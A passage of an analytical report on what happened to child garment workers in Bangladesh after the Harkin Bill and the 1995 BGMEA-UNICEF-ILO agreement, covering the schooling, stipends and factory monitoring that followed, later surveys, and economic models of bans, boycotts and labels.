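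Children were already doing these jobs before the Harkin Bill. In November 1990 the Los Angeles Times described two brothers in Dhaka. The 13-year-old pedalled a rickshaw from dawn to dusk, and the 10-year-old broke stones and bricks on a high-rise building site. Together they earned about $2 a day, which was not enough to keep their family of seven in its slum.

Bellamy's report contains similar cases from an unpublished set of interviews for UNICEF in Bangladesh. Amina had started earning at seven by collecting waste paper. At ten she was breaking bricks for building sites, and her fingers hurt when the hammer slipped. Julekha had been a domestic servant since she was ten, and her employers locked her in the house when they went out. Neither girl's account includes garment work, but a researcher who met Amina on a building site in 1994 could easily have taken her for a victim of the Harkin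 Bill. Rakib, a ten-year-old boy in the same set of interviews, had lost his garment job for being under age and was now at school. He hoped that studying would get him a good job so that he could help his mother.

The timing of any study would also have mattered. Many of the children were 13, and a 13-year-old who lost her job in the autumn of 1993 could have returned to factory work within a year, lawfully if she had a medical certificate. Researchers might have found her breaking stones after three months but back at a sewing machine after eighteen. Nobody has identified the dates of the study that Bellamy cited, so there's no way of knowing whether the children it found were in temporary work or stuck in those jobs.

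The threat of a ban also changed the lives of people other than the dismissed children. Factories still needed workers to trim thread, so adults presumably took over much of the work at higher wages, and some of those adults had children. Younger children who might have started work in the factories in 1994 or 1995 may have been turned away. Some of them perhaps stayed in school a little longer, and some perhaps went to break bricks. Any overall judgement of the threat's effects should include all these people, but a study that followed only the dismissed children would have missed them.

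Even so, the children who lost factory jobs very likely suffered for it, at least at first. Of the girls Khair interviewed, 70 per cent said they had chosen factory work themselves. A girl who lost such a job and went straight to breaking stones for less money is unlikely to have welcomed the change. Alam noted that better-off families in Dhaka were complaining that they couldn't find servants, because women and children preferred the factories. It is not known how many of the dismissed children moved to worse work, how long they stayed in it, or whether anything the other children gained made up for the harm.

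### How the story changed in the retelling

Later writers were much less careful. *Seeking reliable evidence*, an online forum post by someone looking for the research behind the story, collects several versions of it. In one, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that Bangladeshi factories had stopped employing children as a direct result of Harkin's proposal, and that according to the charity Oxfam the displaced children had ended up in worse jobs or on the streets. He added that a "significant number" had been forced into prostitution.

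Bellamy had said that researchers traced some of the children and found some of those in worse situations. Krugman described this as what happened to the displaced children in general. He also wrote that Harkin wanted to ban imports from countries that employed underage workers, but the bill applied to particular industries. The factories had not stopped employing children, since survey teams were still finding them in about 900 factories in 1995.

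It isn't clear why Krugman attributed the findings to Oxfam. The forum poster looked through some of Oxfam's publications and could not find the study. Oxfam may have done its own research that is now hard to trace. But the findings are so similar to Bellamy's that Oxfam may only have repeated UNICEF's account, or someone may have confused the two organisations.

In another version quoted in the post, also attributed to Oxfam, "a factory in Bangladesh laid off 50,000 children", and Krugman's "significant number" who became prostitutes is now "a large number". The whole industry had about 1,500 factories and 700,000 workers, an average of fewer than 500 children and adults per factory, so it is implausible that one factory laid off 50,000 children.

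People may have come to believe that most of the children went into terrible work by half remembering and combining two reports. The Department of Labor had reported a belief that most of them had found other jobs, many still in garments, and Bellamy had reported that some were in prostitution or other dangerous work. The combined story was also useful in arguments about trade, because in it, well-meaning foreigners drove children out of factories and into brothels.

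Some accounts were more cautious. *Child Labor in Apparel Sector*, a page on the clothing-trade website Apparel Search, mentions the 1995 agreement but concludes only that it is "possible" that sudden dismissals put children in danger where governments do nothing to help them. It also calls for more research.

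## Did the 1995 agreement get children into school and out of garment work?

By the time BGMEA, UNICEF and the ILO signed their agreement on 4 July 1995, factories had probably dismissed most of their child workers. The agreement could only help the ones who were left. Under the agreement, survey teams would visit the factories and register workers under 14, and UNICEF would organise schools for them. Each child at school would receive 300 taka, about $7, a month towards the lost wages. The ILO would monitor the factories to make sure that children did not come back.

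The parties agreed to move every child from work to school by 31 October 1995. Owners were not to hire any more children under 14, or to dismiss those they already employed until there were schools to take them. New Tactics adds that BGMEA promised to offer jobs to qualified members of the children's families, and that the children were supposed to be allowed back into the industry once they reached the legal age.

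The draft that BGMEA's members had voted down in May would have let children over eleven combine factory work with school. The children's average age was just over 13, so this would probably have covered most of them, and their families would have kept at least part of a wage. But UNICEF and the American embassy would have been openly accepting work that the Factories Act prohibited, and no factory using the arrangement could have told buyers it was free of child labour. The final agreement followed the law, but families had to give up the child's whole wage.

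Some children combined school and work anyway. Shahjahan, whom Alam found both at a special school and in a tailor's shop, thought he had the best of both worlds. Sabeena, her family's breadwinner, worked in the garment factory and paid a private tutor for lessons that started at about eleven at night, usually by candlelight. Bangladesh's Labour Act of 2006 allowed light work from the age of 12 if it did not interfere with schooling, which is similar to what the rejected draft proposed.

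### A reason to dismiss children before the survey

Employers were to pay half of each child's stipend, or 150 taka a month. Only registered children could claim a stipend, so an owner who dismissed a child before the survey teams arrived owed her nothing.

Owners would have saved little by keeping children off the register. The factories where the teams found children had about 12 each, so half of the children's stipends would have cost a typical factory 1,800 taka ($42) a month. Registering another 40,000 children would have cost the industry about $1.7 million a year, when it was selling about $900 million of clothes a year to the United States. Judged on the money alone, Bhattacharya's claim that owners sacked that many children to limit what they owed is therefore hard to believe.

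But registration had other drawbacks for factories. Registering a child put a breach of the Factories Act on record, and a factory that had employed children could expect the monitors to return. A factory could avoid all of this by dismissing the children before they were registered. The agreement forbade such dismissals, but a child whom the factory had kept off its books would have had trouble proving that she had worked there.

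### Who got into the schools

The schools opened late. By the time the survey teams finished their work, which ran from August to November 1995, the deadline for moving the children had passed. The first school opened in January 1996, the ILO's monitoring project formally began only in July, and 2,200 children had enrolled by August. In October the US embassy set a new deadline, and teams from the ILO, BGMEA and the government searched the factories in what they called an intensive child collection drive. They found 5,674 under-age workers, 15 months after the agreement. Some had presumably been waiting for a school place since the survey, and others had probably started work after it.

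Most of the registered children enrolled once school places were available. When Alam wrote, 8,067 of the 10,547 had enrolled, or 76 per cent. New Tactics says that UNICEF and two non-governmental organisations eventually created 353 schools, and that over 9,740 children had enrolled before May 1998. That is about 28 pupils per school. The children were to get three years of informal education and then move into ordinary schools.

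The results look much worse over a longer period. *Addressing Child Labor in the Bangladesh Garment Industry*, a joint synthesis of UNICEF and ILO evaluations published by the two agencies in 2004, reports that monitors identified 27,951 child workers between August 1995 and December 2001, and that 8,517 of them (30 per cent) enrolled in the programme's schools. New Tactics gives a higher enrolment figure for 1998, 9,740. Perhaps one figure includes every child who ever signed up and the other leaves out those who soon disappeared. But even 9,740 would be only 35 per cent of the children identified.

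The agreement seems to have provided schooling mainly for the children who were in the factories during its first year or two. Between Alam's count and the end of 2001, monitors found roughly 17,400 more children, but enrolment rose by only 450 on the evaluation's figure, or about 1,700 on New Tactics' figure. At most about one in ten of the children found later seem to have gone to the schools.

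Some of the others were not eligible. The schools taught only up to Grade Five, so children who had finished primary school could not enrol, even if they were too young to work in the factories. Alam noticed that this penalised the better students. According to the joint evaluation, children over 13 may not have been eligible either. For a 13-year-old with a few months to wait, it may have made sense to stay at home, or to work somewhere less strict, and return to the factory at 14. Other reasons given in the evaluation are a shortage of schools, poverty, and many families never having heard of the programme or its stipend.

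The agreement also did little for the children whom factories had dismissed in 1993. Alam reports that the schools did not admit unregistered children, whatever their age or education. Children who had left the industry two years earlier were no longer in the factories to be registered. The 8,517 pupils were mostly children who were still working in 1995 or later, so the share of the earlier group who got a place may have been close to zero, rather than the 17 per cent obtained by dividing 8,517 by the usual figure of 50,000 dismissals.

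Enrolment figures also show little about how long children stayed. There is no reliable count of how many finished the course, but some 2,692 children, just under a tenth of all those monitors had identified, went on to vocational training under the two agreements. Boys and girls took part in almost equal numbers. To qualify, a child had to be at least 13, preferably over 14, and have attended one of the schools regularly for two years.

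Much of the training came too late for the children it was designed for. In June 1997 the ILO and UNICEF applied for Italian money for training and small loans to families, but the project did not start until late 1999. By then many of the children had turned 14 and left school, and were either working or impossible to trace. A larger Norwegian project started in September 2000, aiming to train 3,350 former child workers and raise the incomes of 1,116 families. In July 2001 its managers cut these targets to 1,800 children, now including siblings of former workers, and 300 families.

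In a 1999 appraisal of the Harkin Bill and the schooling programme, the economists Mafizur Rahman, Rasheda Khanam and Nur Uddin Absar judged the schooling inadequate for the children who had lost their jobs. An ILO worker who spoke to Alam doubted that it had done much even for those who enrolled. The worker said that in three years a factory helper could have become a machine operator, with better pay and some savings, while a child who spent those years in school would return to the same job as before. "We have spent millions of dollars on 8,000 children," the worker said, and thought the money itself could have transformed their lives.

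The first part of that complaint is plausible. The U.S. Department of Labor alone granted nearly $2.1 million, about enough to pay 8,000 children the full stipend for three years. But some of that money paid for monitoring, which was meant to keep other children out of the factories. And a few years of school might have benefited a girl in ways that comparing her wages with her friends' at 16 would miss. Researchers would have had to follow the pupils into adulthood to find out.

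### The stipend and the lost wage

The 300 taka stipend was a reasonable replacement for the wages of the worst-paid children. AAFLI had found in 1994 that children usually earned 300 to 500 taka a month, so the stipend was at least 60 per cent of a typical wage, and children received it for a few hours of lessons instead of a day in the factory. By Alam's time, children still accepted wages of 500 taka a month, although the legal minimum for a helper had risen to 930.

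The stipend was the same for every child, so it was least attractive to those who earned the most, often the older children of 12 and 13 who made up much of the workforce. According to Khanam, a child worker in the 1990s could easily earn 1,000 taka a month, more than three times the stipend. Sabeena, who already worked a machine, earned over seven times the stipend with overtime, and laughed when Alam suggested that she go to school.

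Children also could not rely on being paid. None of the children Alam interviewed had received everything they were owed. At a school in Mirpur, in the north of Dhaka, pupils crowded round a field worker to ask when they would be paid. Some field workers had promised much more than 300 taka to raise their enrolment figures. Irregular and missing payments became one of the main reasons children dropped out. The partners had also planned to give pupils food, but no donor would pay for it.

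According to the joint evaluation, most of the families whose children moved from the factories to the schools lost significant income. About 80 per cent of the children asked said they ate less after losing their garment jobs, though it is unclear how many were asked. The evaluation refers to "considerable speculation and reporting" that many of the children who didn't go to school had been forced into hazardous work, particularly sex work. UNICEF reported in 1996 that researchers had traced children into prostitution, but a 2004 document it produced with the ILO still described the claim that this had happened to a considerable number as partly speculation.

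### What the monitors found

From December 1996, twelve teams inspected the factories. Each had two monitors from the ILO, one from the government and one from BGMEA, and at least one of the four was a woman. The teams included nobody from trade unions or non-governmental organisations, because BGMEA claimed that these groups lacked objectivity.

The teams graded each factory on its record. If they found a child working, the factory dropped to grade C and they visited every month. They visited grade B factories every two months. After three clean inspections, a factory got an A and a visit every four months. New Tactics notes that the inspectors advised owners rather than policing them, and looked only at child labour, not wages or working conditions. This narrow remit helped owners to trust them, but it also meant that inspectors did not have to act on safety hazards such as locked fire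 exits.

The teams had a heavy workload. If BGMEA had 2,500 member factories, as New Tactics says, the teams would have had to make 7,500 visits a year even with every factory graded A, or two or three visits per team every working day. Factories graded B or C needed many more visits.

The share of factories where monitors found children fell from about 42.5 per cent in 1995 to 4.5 per cent in 2000, according to New Tactics. The joint evaluation gives about 7 per cent for 2001 and 1 per cent for 2003. Either a few factories went back to hiring children after 2000 or the two sources calculated the share differently, but the downward trend is clear. The share of factories with an A rose from 42 per cent in 1997 to 92 per cent in 2003.

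These are percentages of factories with at least one child worker, so they do not show how many children were working, or whether the children working in 1995 went to school. Any child who was nine or older that year had turned 14 by 2000 and was no longer counted, whether or not she had gone to school. The fall therefore mainly means that factories had stopped hiring new children as the earlier ones grew up.

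Factories must have kept hiring under-age workers for some time after promising not to. The initial survey found between 9,500 and 12,300 children, depending on the source, but by the end of 2001 monitors had found nearly 28,000 in total. Even if the survey missed a few thousand, that would not explain the difference.

Most of the decline was probably real, though concealment may also account for some of it. Factories had long experience of hiding children from visitors, and a small 13-year-old could buy a certificate giving her age as 14. But widespread deception would have been hard to keep up for seven years in more than 2,000 factories, with inspections at least three times a year.

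Regular inspection, backed by the fear of losing American buyers, seems a likelier cause of the fall in factory child labour than schooling. The second agreement, which the Department of Labor dates to June 2000 and other accounts to July, ended the monthly stipend. By then so few pupils were left that UNICEF and BRAC, a large Bangladeshi development organisation that had run many of the schools, had withdrawn from the teaching. The share of factories with child workers still fell to about 1 per cent by 2003.

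Child labour in the garment factories fell even though the project was poorly run by this time. The steering committee, on which the partners sat with the US embassy as an observer, had held 26 meetings by October 1996. After that it met three or four times a year until April 2000, so it never met under the second agreement. According to the ILO's own 2004 evaluation, the partners failed to agree on a transparent system of penalties for factories that broke the rules, and BGMEA paid late and less than expected. BGMEA was also not ready to take over the monitoring, as the partners had planned. Despite these problems, exporters still had a reason to keep children out as long as someone was inspecting the factories.

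### Garment work that the monitors did not see

The monitors visited only factories that belonged to BGMEA. The association acknowledged that factories subcontracted orders, but said they did so only to other registered factories. If so, an absence of child labour in the registered factories would have meant that exported garments were made without it.

Later research contradicts this. Sarah Labowitz and Dorothée Baumann-Pauly, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, estimated in 2015 that 7,000 factories with about 5 million workers made clothes for export. About half supplied foreign brands directly, and the rest took work from other factories. Around a third of the 479 factories they surveyed were informal subcontractors, registered with neither the government nor a trade association. These subcontractors employed 55 people on average, often on a single process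 such as sewing, washing or dyeing, and 91 per cent produced at least partly for export. The survey teams saw children working in informal factories, although the study was not about child labour.

ICF International, a consultancy that studied informal garment production for the U.S. Department of Labor in 2012, also observed fewer children in large workplaces than in small ones. The department's *2021 Findings on the Worst Forms of Child Labor* describes children in informal garment workshops who work up to 16 hours a day, carry heavy loads, use dangerous machines and handle chemicals without protection. If these conditions are typical, they are worse than those Khair saw in the export factories of the 1990s.

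None of this proves that the agreement pushed children into the workshops. In 1994, a year before the agreement but after the mass dismissals, AAFLI already believed that most of the remaining child workers were in subcontracting. Without a count of the children in workshops before 1992, we can't tell whether their number rose or whether the workshops only stood out because the registered factories had improved. The industry had also grown from about 700,000 workers to 5 million, so the number of children in workshops could have risen a great deal even if no factory had dismissed a child.

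### The survey of Dhaka's slums

The Overseas Development Institute, a research institute in London, worked with BRAC University to survey households in Dhaka slums, rather than factories, between November 2015 and January 2016. According to *Child labour and education* (Quattri and Watkins, 2016), the researchers chose eight districts that scored badly on measures such as crowding, sanitation and illiteracy. Within these they picked 38 smaller areas where, among other things, at least 30 per cent of children aged 6 to 14 were out of school. They listed 4,500 households and interviewed about 2,700 children as well as their parents.

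Fifteen per cent of the children aged 6 to 14 were working, as were almost half of the 14-year-olds. These rates are probably higher than in Dhaka's slums generally, because the researchers deliberately looked for places where many children were not at school. Working children averaged 64 hours a week, which left little time for school. Fewer than 3 per cent of children at any age combined work with school, so the compromise in the rejected 1995 draft was very rare here.

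62 per cent of the working girls and 13 per cent of the working boys said their main job was in the formal garment sector, which was supposed to be almost free of children. Quattri and Watkins had not expected this and urged caution about it, but they thought it pointed to a systemic failure of enforcement.

Their caution is justified. The finding depends on 148 girls and 40 boys, and nobody checked their answers at the workplace. The questionnaire offered a choice between "sewing clothes", meaning informal work, and "garment worker", meaning formal work. Interviewers told anyone unsure that formal work meant a job in a large or medium-sized factory. A 12-year-old has no way of knowing whether her employer is registered, and she might well call a subcontractor with 55 workers a factory.

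Just under half of the garment workers were 13 or younger. The others were 14, old enough for a factory job under Bangladeshi law, although not for a 64-hour week, and the monitors of the 1990s would not have counted them as child workers. So the survey found roughly 90 children out of 2,700 whose employment would have broken the 1995 agreement, if they did work in registered factories.

Some children probably still worked in garment factories. One factory manager told the researchers that he employed about ten children between 11 and 14, and did not think this was illegal. The children had appointment letters, attendance cards and photo identity cards, and they sewed, cut thread and checked material. His was probably not the only such factory, but one interview is not enough to establish how common they were.

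The survey shows where children were working in one winter, 20 years after the agreement, but not where they had worked before. Quattri and Watkins suspected that many children start in informal workshops and later move into formal factories. A child working in a workshop may therefore never have lost a factory job.

Their report includes one clear case of a child who was removed from one garment factory under the age rule and went to work in another. A day labourer in the Kafrul district, whom they call Mohammed Jamal, said that his 12-year-old daughter had lost her job when the managers discovered that she was under age. She then found a similar job at another factory, where she worked 12 or 13 hours a day, six or seven days a week.

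Working children's families needed the money. Fathers of working children earned on average about 6,600 taka a month, compared with nearly 11,600 for fathers whose children did not work. With the wages of children and other relatives included, the two groups of households had almost the same total income, a little over 17,000 taka. A working child contributed about $47 a month, nearly seven times the 1990s stipend in dollars, though prices had also risen. Quattri and Watkins recommended basing any future payments to slum families on their children's current earnings.

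The survey also missed any girls who were shut out of garment factories and became live-in domestic servants or ended up on the streets, because it covered only children living with their families. It did not count housework as work either. The Department of Labor cites a 2018 survey that found more than 400,000 children in domestic work in Bangladesh. The ILO had given a similar figure for 2006, so the number may have changed little, but it is unclear from either figure how many had once worked in garments.

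### National figures

Bangladesh's 2013 national survey is broader but even less useful for tracing the agreement's effects. It estimated that 3.45 million children aged 5 to 17 were working. Of these, 1.7 million were in child labour as Bangladeshi law defines it, including 1.28 million in hazardous work. Manufacturing accounted for about a third of child labour, an unusually high share for a poor country. The survey did not cover domestic servants, and its figures are now more than a decade old.

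The survey counted about 430,000 child labourers aged 6 to 11 but only 39,000 aged 12 or 13, although children generally become more likely to work as they get older. This is probably because the law counts any job as child labour until a child turns 12, then allows up to 42 hours of light work a week. A child could therefore turn 12, keep the same job and no longer be counted.

Earlier surveys used different definitions and age groups, so the apparent decline in child labour since 2005 may partly reflect changes in measurement. Even with identical definitions, comparing two national totals could not separate the effect of the garment agreement from the effects of economic growth and the spread of schooling. It also could not show whether the children who left the factories had stopped working.

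Inspection figures are no better for this purpose. In 2013 the government's factory inspectors filed six child labour cases in court. In 2023 they identified 3,459 violations, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *2023 Findings on the Worst Forms of Child Labor*. These figures aren't comparable, because the first counts court cases and the second counts violations found. A larger number may also only mean that inspectors were looking harder.

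In its third phase, which began in 2001, the project tested a system for tracking former child workers who had benefited from at least one part of the programme. Even if the system had worked perfectly, it would have missed children who received no help, including most of those dismissed before the survey teams first visited the factories in 1995.

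## Why can closing one industry to children move them instead of ending their work?

Nobody recorded where most of the dismissed garment workers went. Since the late 1990s, several economists have built mathematical models of child labour, some with the Harkin Bill in mind, to try to work out what a family in the workers' position would do. They use the models to identify when a ban would end children's work and when it would move them to other work.

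The models are not evidence of what happened to the children dismissed in Bangladesh, because that story helped prompt the theory. *The Economics of Child Labor* (Basu and Van, 1998) took its account of the children from a July 1995 newspaper commentary, which reported that they were breaking bricks or working as prostitutes. *Child Labour* (Jafarey and Lahiri, 2001), a survey of the economic research, stated that most of them had taken more hazardous jobs and cited UNICEF, although Bellamy had written only that "some" had.

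### Low wages and child labour can sustain each other

Basu and Van make two main assumptions. The first, the luxury axiom, is that a family sends its children to work only when its income from other sources is very low. A child's time away from work is a luxury in the sense that poor families choose it as soon as they can afford it. The second, the substitution axiom, is that adults can do the jobs that children do.

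Basu and Van support the luxury axiom by pointing out that children from families who aren't poor seldom work, even in very poor countries. They also cite a study of nineteenth-century Philadelphia, which found that children were less likely to work if their father earned more. They accept that some parents exploit their children, but think poverty is a much more likely explanation when whole populations of children work.

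The substitution axiom fits Dhaka's garment factories well, since most of the children were helpers who did jobs an adult could easily do, such as trimming thread. The luxury axiom fits less well because it assumes that parents decide whether a child works, and most of the girls in Khair's survey said they had chosen factory work themselves.

In the simplest version of the model, every family has one adult, who always works, and one child. Each person needs at least *s* taka a month. The child works if the adult wage, *A*, is below 2*s*, and otherwise stays at home. A child does a fraction *g* of an adult's work, so where firms hire both, they pay a child *gA*. At a lower child wage, firms would hire only children, and at a higher one, only adults.

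With *N* families, the labour supply is *N* when adult wages are high and *N* + *gN* when they are low. Low adult wages bring children into work, and the extra labour helps to keep adult wages low.

In an invented example, a family needs 1,000 taka a month and a child does half an adult's work. If no children work, labour is scarce and firms pay adults 1,100 taka. That covers a family's needs, so no parent sends a child to work. If all the children work, the labour supply is 50% larger and the adult wage falls to 700 taka. Because that is less than a family needs, every child works, earning 350 taka.

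Both situations are stable, and the same economy could be in either. One family can't move the economy from the bad situation to the good one, because a parent who keeps her child at home gives up 350 taka and barely affects the general wage.

A complete ban could end child labour if the government enforced it in every kind of work. Without child workers, the adult wage would rise from 700 to 1,100 taka, and family income would rise from 1,050 to 1,100. The government could later repeal the ban and the children would stay at home, because their parents would earn enough. Basu and Van call this a "benign intervention" because the law no longer constrains anyone once wages have risen.

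A ban on child labour doesn't work everywhere. In a poorer economy, the adult wage might be 600 taka with children working and 800 without them. Even 800 is less than a family needs, so child labour is the only stable outcome. A ban would raise the adult's pay by 200 taka, but the family would lose the child's 300, so its income would fall from 900 taka to 800 and it would have a strong incentive to break the law.

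A ban makes a working family poorer if the new adult wage is less than (1 + *g*) times the old one. In the example, adult pay would have to rise by half to make up for the child's lost wages. With *m* children the multiple is (1 + *mg*), so larger families need a larger rise.

In rich economies, at the other extreme, adult wages are high enough to keep children out of work with or without a ban. Basu and Van suggest that Britain may have passed through all three stages during the nineteenth century, and that a ban would have mattered mainly in the middle one.

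Even there, a ban could hurt some people. Jafarey and Lahiri note that adult wages might take time to rise after children stop work, and that families would need help in the meantime. Basu and Van write that a blanket ban would almost always harm children who have no family and decide for themselves whether to work. Higher adult wages would have helped Moyna, the orphan Alam met, very little if she was her household's only earner.

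### A ban on part of the economy

Basu and Van study a partial ban, such as Harkin's would have been, by dividing identical firms into "red" ones, where the government can enforce the ban, and "green" ones, where it can't. Workers move freely between the two groups.

If few firms are closed to children, adults fill all the jobs in them, and the children work in the other firms alongside the remaining adults. Wages don't change, and just as many children work as before.

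The ban affects wages only if the firms barred from hiring children need more labour than all the adults can supply. This happens when those firms' share of the economy's labour exceeds 1/(1 + *mg*), where *mg* is the work a family's children can do relative to one adult's. If each family has one child who does half an adult's work, the threshold is two-thirds, and with two such children it is half. Bangladesh's garment industry was far below these levels, since the country's child workers alone far outnumbered everyone the industry employed.

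When a ban covers more than a threshold share of firms, those firms compete for adult workers and bid up their wages. Children crowd into the remaining firms, where their wages fall. Under some conditions every child still works, and the family gains only if the adult's raise exceeds the children's lost wages. A partial ban has the same effect as a complete one only when it covers nearly all firms.

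In Basu and Van's small-ban case, a dismissed child loses nothing because she can earn the same wage at another firm. But the girls in Khair's survey strongly preferred factory work to domestic service. How much a ban hurts children therefore depends on how much worse their next job is, which this simple model leaves out.

### What a lower wage does to a child's hours

In an invented example, a family needs 400 taka a month from its daughter's work, on top of what the adults earn. Her monthly hours equal 400 taka divided by her hourly wage.

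| Situation | Needed from her work | Hourly wage | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garment factory, no ban | 400 taka | 5 taka | 80 |
| Ban, with other work available | 400 taka | 3 taka | 133 |
| Ban, other work and a 300-taka stipend | 100 taka | 3 taka | 33 |
| Adult wages rise by 400 taka | nothing | any | 0 |

The hourly wages are higher, and the factory hours much shorter, than the real ones in Dhaka.

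In the example, the ban moves the girl from a job that pays 5 taka an hour to one that pays 3, so she works two-thirds longer to earn the same amount. A factory inspector would report 80 fewer hours of child labour a month, but the total across the city would have risen by 53 hours.

A stipend of 300 taka cuts her work to 33 hours a month, which she could perhaps fit around school. But if a payment is late, as often happened in the Bangladeshi schools, she is back to working 133 hours that month.

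She stops work completely if the adults in her family earn another 400 taka. For a single earner on the legal minimum of 627 taka for unskilled garment work, that would be a raise of nearly two-thirds.

Banning child labour in one small industry is unlikely to end the children's work. Suppose garment factories dismissed 50,000 children who each did half an adult's work. The factories would need 25,000 adults to replace them, very few in a country with millions of poor workers. The dismissed children would also look for other jobs, where they would compete with adults and hold wages down. The adults who got the factory jobs would gain, but they would not necessarily be the dismissed children's parents.

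The increase in hours depends on the assumption that the family must have exactly 400 taka. If the money paid for things the family could do without, the parents might decide that 3 taka an hour wasn't worth it and keep their daughter at home. Economists call the tendency of a poorer family to work more the income effect, and the tendency of people to work less when work pays less the substitution effect. The example includes only the income effect. Statistical studies are needed to determine which effect is stronger in practice.

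A child can also work only so many hours. At 1 taka an hour, the girl would need to work 400 hours a month, or more than 13 hours every day. The family would then have to send a brother or sister to work as well, or live on less.

### Boycotts that lower children's pay

A child's wage can fall even if she stays in the same industry. *Is product boycott a good idea for controlling child labor?* (Basu and Zarghamee, 2009) studies a boycott in which consumers will buy goods made with child labour, but only at a discount. If a carpet made by adults sells for $100, one made with child labour might sell for $80.

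Under the boycott, a firm that hires even one child has to sell everything at a discount, so in the model it might as well hire only children, while its competitors hire only adults. Basu and Zarghamee recognise that this separation is too neat, since real firms would need adult supervisors. Even so, the model shows that firms that employ children can stay in business only by paying them less, so the discount comes out of the children's wages.

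In the model's notation, an adult produces goods worth *b* and earns that much. The family needs *s*, and goods made by children sell for a fraction α of the normal price. A child's wage is then α*gb*. The number of full-time child workers the family needs is the shortfall divided by the child's wage:

(*s* − *b*) / (α*gb*)

A boycott lowers α, and because α is in the denominator, child labour rises. If α falls by 20 per cent, child labour rises by 25 per cent. In the earlier invented example, where a family needed 1,000 taka a month and the adult earned 700, a child whose full-time pay was 350 taka could earn the missing 300 by working 86 per cent of full-time hours. If the boycott cuts her full-time pay to 280 taka, the family needs 107 per cent of a full-time child's hours, so a second child has to start work.

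Child labour can increase in this way only if adults earn less than the family needs and children have time to work more. If every child already works full time, child labour can't increase, and the family gets poorer.

A severe enough boycott would instead reduce child labour. If children's pay fell so low that the work was no longer worth the strain, parents would give up on reaching the target and keep them at home. As a boycott gets stronger, child labour might rise, level off and then suddenly fall. Basu and Zarghamee stress that this fall might not help children, because their families may still be short of money. It would help them if the economy could then settle into the high-wage outcome in Basu and Van's model.

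A boycott could still reduce child labour if it raised adult wages. If consumers switched to carpets made without child labour and bid up their price, the adults who made them might earn more. Basu and Zarghamee doubt that this effect would be large, because adults in a country like Pakistan work in every sector, and demand from a few export trades would hardly change their pay. They acknowledge that this is an empirical question.

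Basu and Van's complete ban succeeds only if adult wages rise substantially when children stop working, whereas Basu and Zarghamee's basic model assumes that adult wages don't change.

Other models of trade pressure give mixed results. *Consumer boycott, household heterogeneity, and child labor* describes a small country where families differ and a boycott affects both adult and child workers. It identifies conditions under which a boycott reduces child labour, with effects that vary by type of household. Grossmann and Michaelis (2007) compare two import taxes on goods made with child labour. They find that a uniform tax fails to reduce child labour, while a tax that varies with the amount of child labour in each good reduces it but leaves the children with less income and consumption.

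Basu and Zarghamee's model also leaves out the local market. All its firms sell to the foreign consumers who are boycotting, so children can't escape the lower wage by changing jobs. If they could earn their old wage working for local customers, a boycott would move them into that work instead of making them work longer.

### Labels that rearrange who makes what

*Are labels effective against child labor?* (Baland and Duprez, 2009) examines the possibility that children barred from one industry move to another instead of stopping work. It considers a label certifying that no child helped make an exported good. Duprez's doctoral thesis, *Three essays on the economics of aid* (2009), includes the joint paper and gives the model in full.

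In Baland and Duprez's model, a poor country grows food and sells some of it to a rich country. Foreign consumers prefer food grown without child labour, while local consumers buy whatever is cheapest. Adults and children can do the same work. The label that identifies food grown without child labour is free and perfectly accurate, so it has a better chance of working than any real label would.

A hypothetical country produces 100 tonnes of rice, of which adults grow 80 and children 20. It exports 30 tonnes, including some grown by children. After a label is introduced for exported rice grown without child labour, adults grow all 30 exported tonnes and another 50 for local buyers, who also buy the children's 20 tonnes. The label is truthful, but the children work as much as they did before.

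Adults don't earn extra for the labelled rice either. If it sold for more, all the eligible adults would switch to growing it until the extra supply brought its price back down to that of unlabelled rice. With both at the same price, children's wages don't fall, so families have no new reason to withdraw their children or make them work longer.

The label can still matter if it leads foreigners to buy more food in total. Prices would rise and families in the poor country would be better off. Even then, child labour might go up or down, because parents would earn more but so would their children.

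If only a few producers can get the label, there may be too little labelled food to satisfy foreign buyers, so its higher price can last. Families who can get the label usually gain. But foreign consumers benefit only if the price of unlabelled food falls, which makes the other families poorer. In one version of the model, child labour falls in the labelled families and stays the same in the others, so the total falls. However, a change in child labour does not show whether families are better off. If unlabelled prices fall and only a few families, chosen at random, get the label, families in the poor country are worse off on average.

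The simple swap would also fail if foreign buyers wanted more than adults could produce, if local buyers insisted on the label too, or if adults couldn't easily do children's work. None of these seems likely for Bangladesh's garment factories, where most workers were already adults and children did simple jobs.

But Dhaka's garment industry exported almost everything it made, so children couldn't switch to making the same shirts for local shops. Some could work for subcontractors, if buyers and inspectors didn't check there. The rest would have had to find a different trade. Children lose nothing in Baland and Duprez's swap because they do the same work after it. A Dhaka child who had to change trades might well have earned less, and then the invented example of the girl working 133 hours would apply.

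### Families that cannot borrow

In all these models, families deal only with the present. A child who goes to school gives up wages now but may earn more as an adult, so school is partly an investment. Jafarey and Lahiri (2002) study this choice in *Will trade sanctions reduce child labour?*, using a model with two periods, two kinds of goods, and families of unequal wealth.

A family that can borrow cheaply can replace a child's wages with a loan and repay it from the child's later earnings, but a family that can't borrow may have to send the child to work even if school would pay off. In the model, child labour falls when poor families can borrow freely from rich ones. Nanivazo (2010), who later tested parts of the theory, reports that Jafarey and Lahiri's *Will Trade Sanctions Reduce Child Labour?* also considered families who could borrow from abroad.

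Access to credit can make a large difference. In their earlier survey, Jafarey and Lahiri cite estimates that primary schooling in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa returns roughly 20 to 40 per cent a year on what a family gives up for it. Schooling would therefore be a good investment for a family that could borrow at 15 per cent. But they note that in many countries the poor can borrow only from landowners or moneylenders, who may charge more than 100 per cent.

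In this kind of model, trade sanctions reduce demand for goods made by unskilled workers, which lowers children's wages. A family then gives up less by sending a child to school, and education becomes more valuable compared with unskilled work. But sanctions also lower the parents' wages. A family that can borrow can take advantage of the better return on schooling, while one that can't may need the child's wages more than before.

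The direction of the effect is uncertain. In *Child Labor, Human Capital, and the Role of Parental Power*, Purkayastha (1998) found that sanctions may sometimes improve a child's education when the family's borrowing is tightly limited, but considered them unsuitable as a general policy because the benefit appeared only under certain conditions.

Better credit might also achieve little by itself. If the schools are bad, borrowing to attend them makes no financial sense, and in Jafarey and Lahiri's own theoretical work, child labour can persist even when credit markets work perfectly. Their survey also describes an argument by the economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson that parents may refuse to borrow because they can't make their grown children help repay the loans. Jafarey and Lahiri question whether this applies in countries where children customarily support their elderly parents.

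### How export standards can weaken support for a general ban

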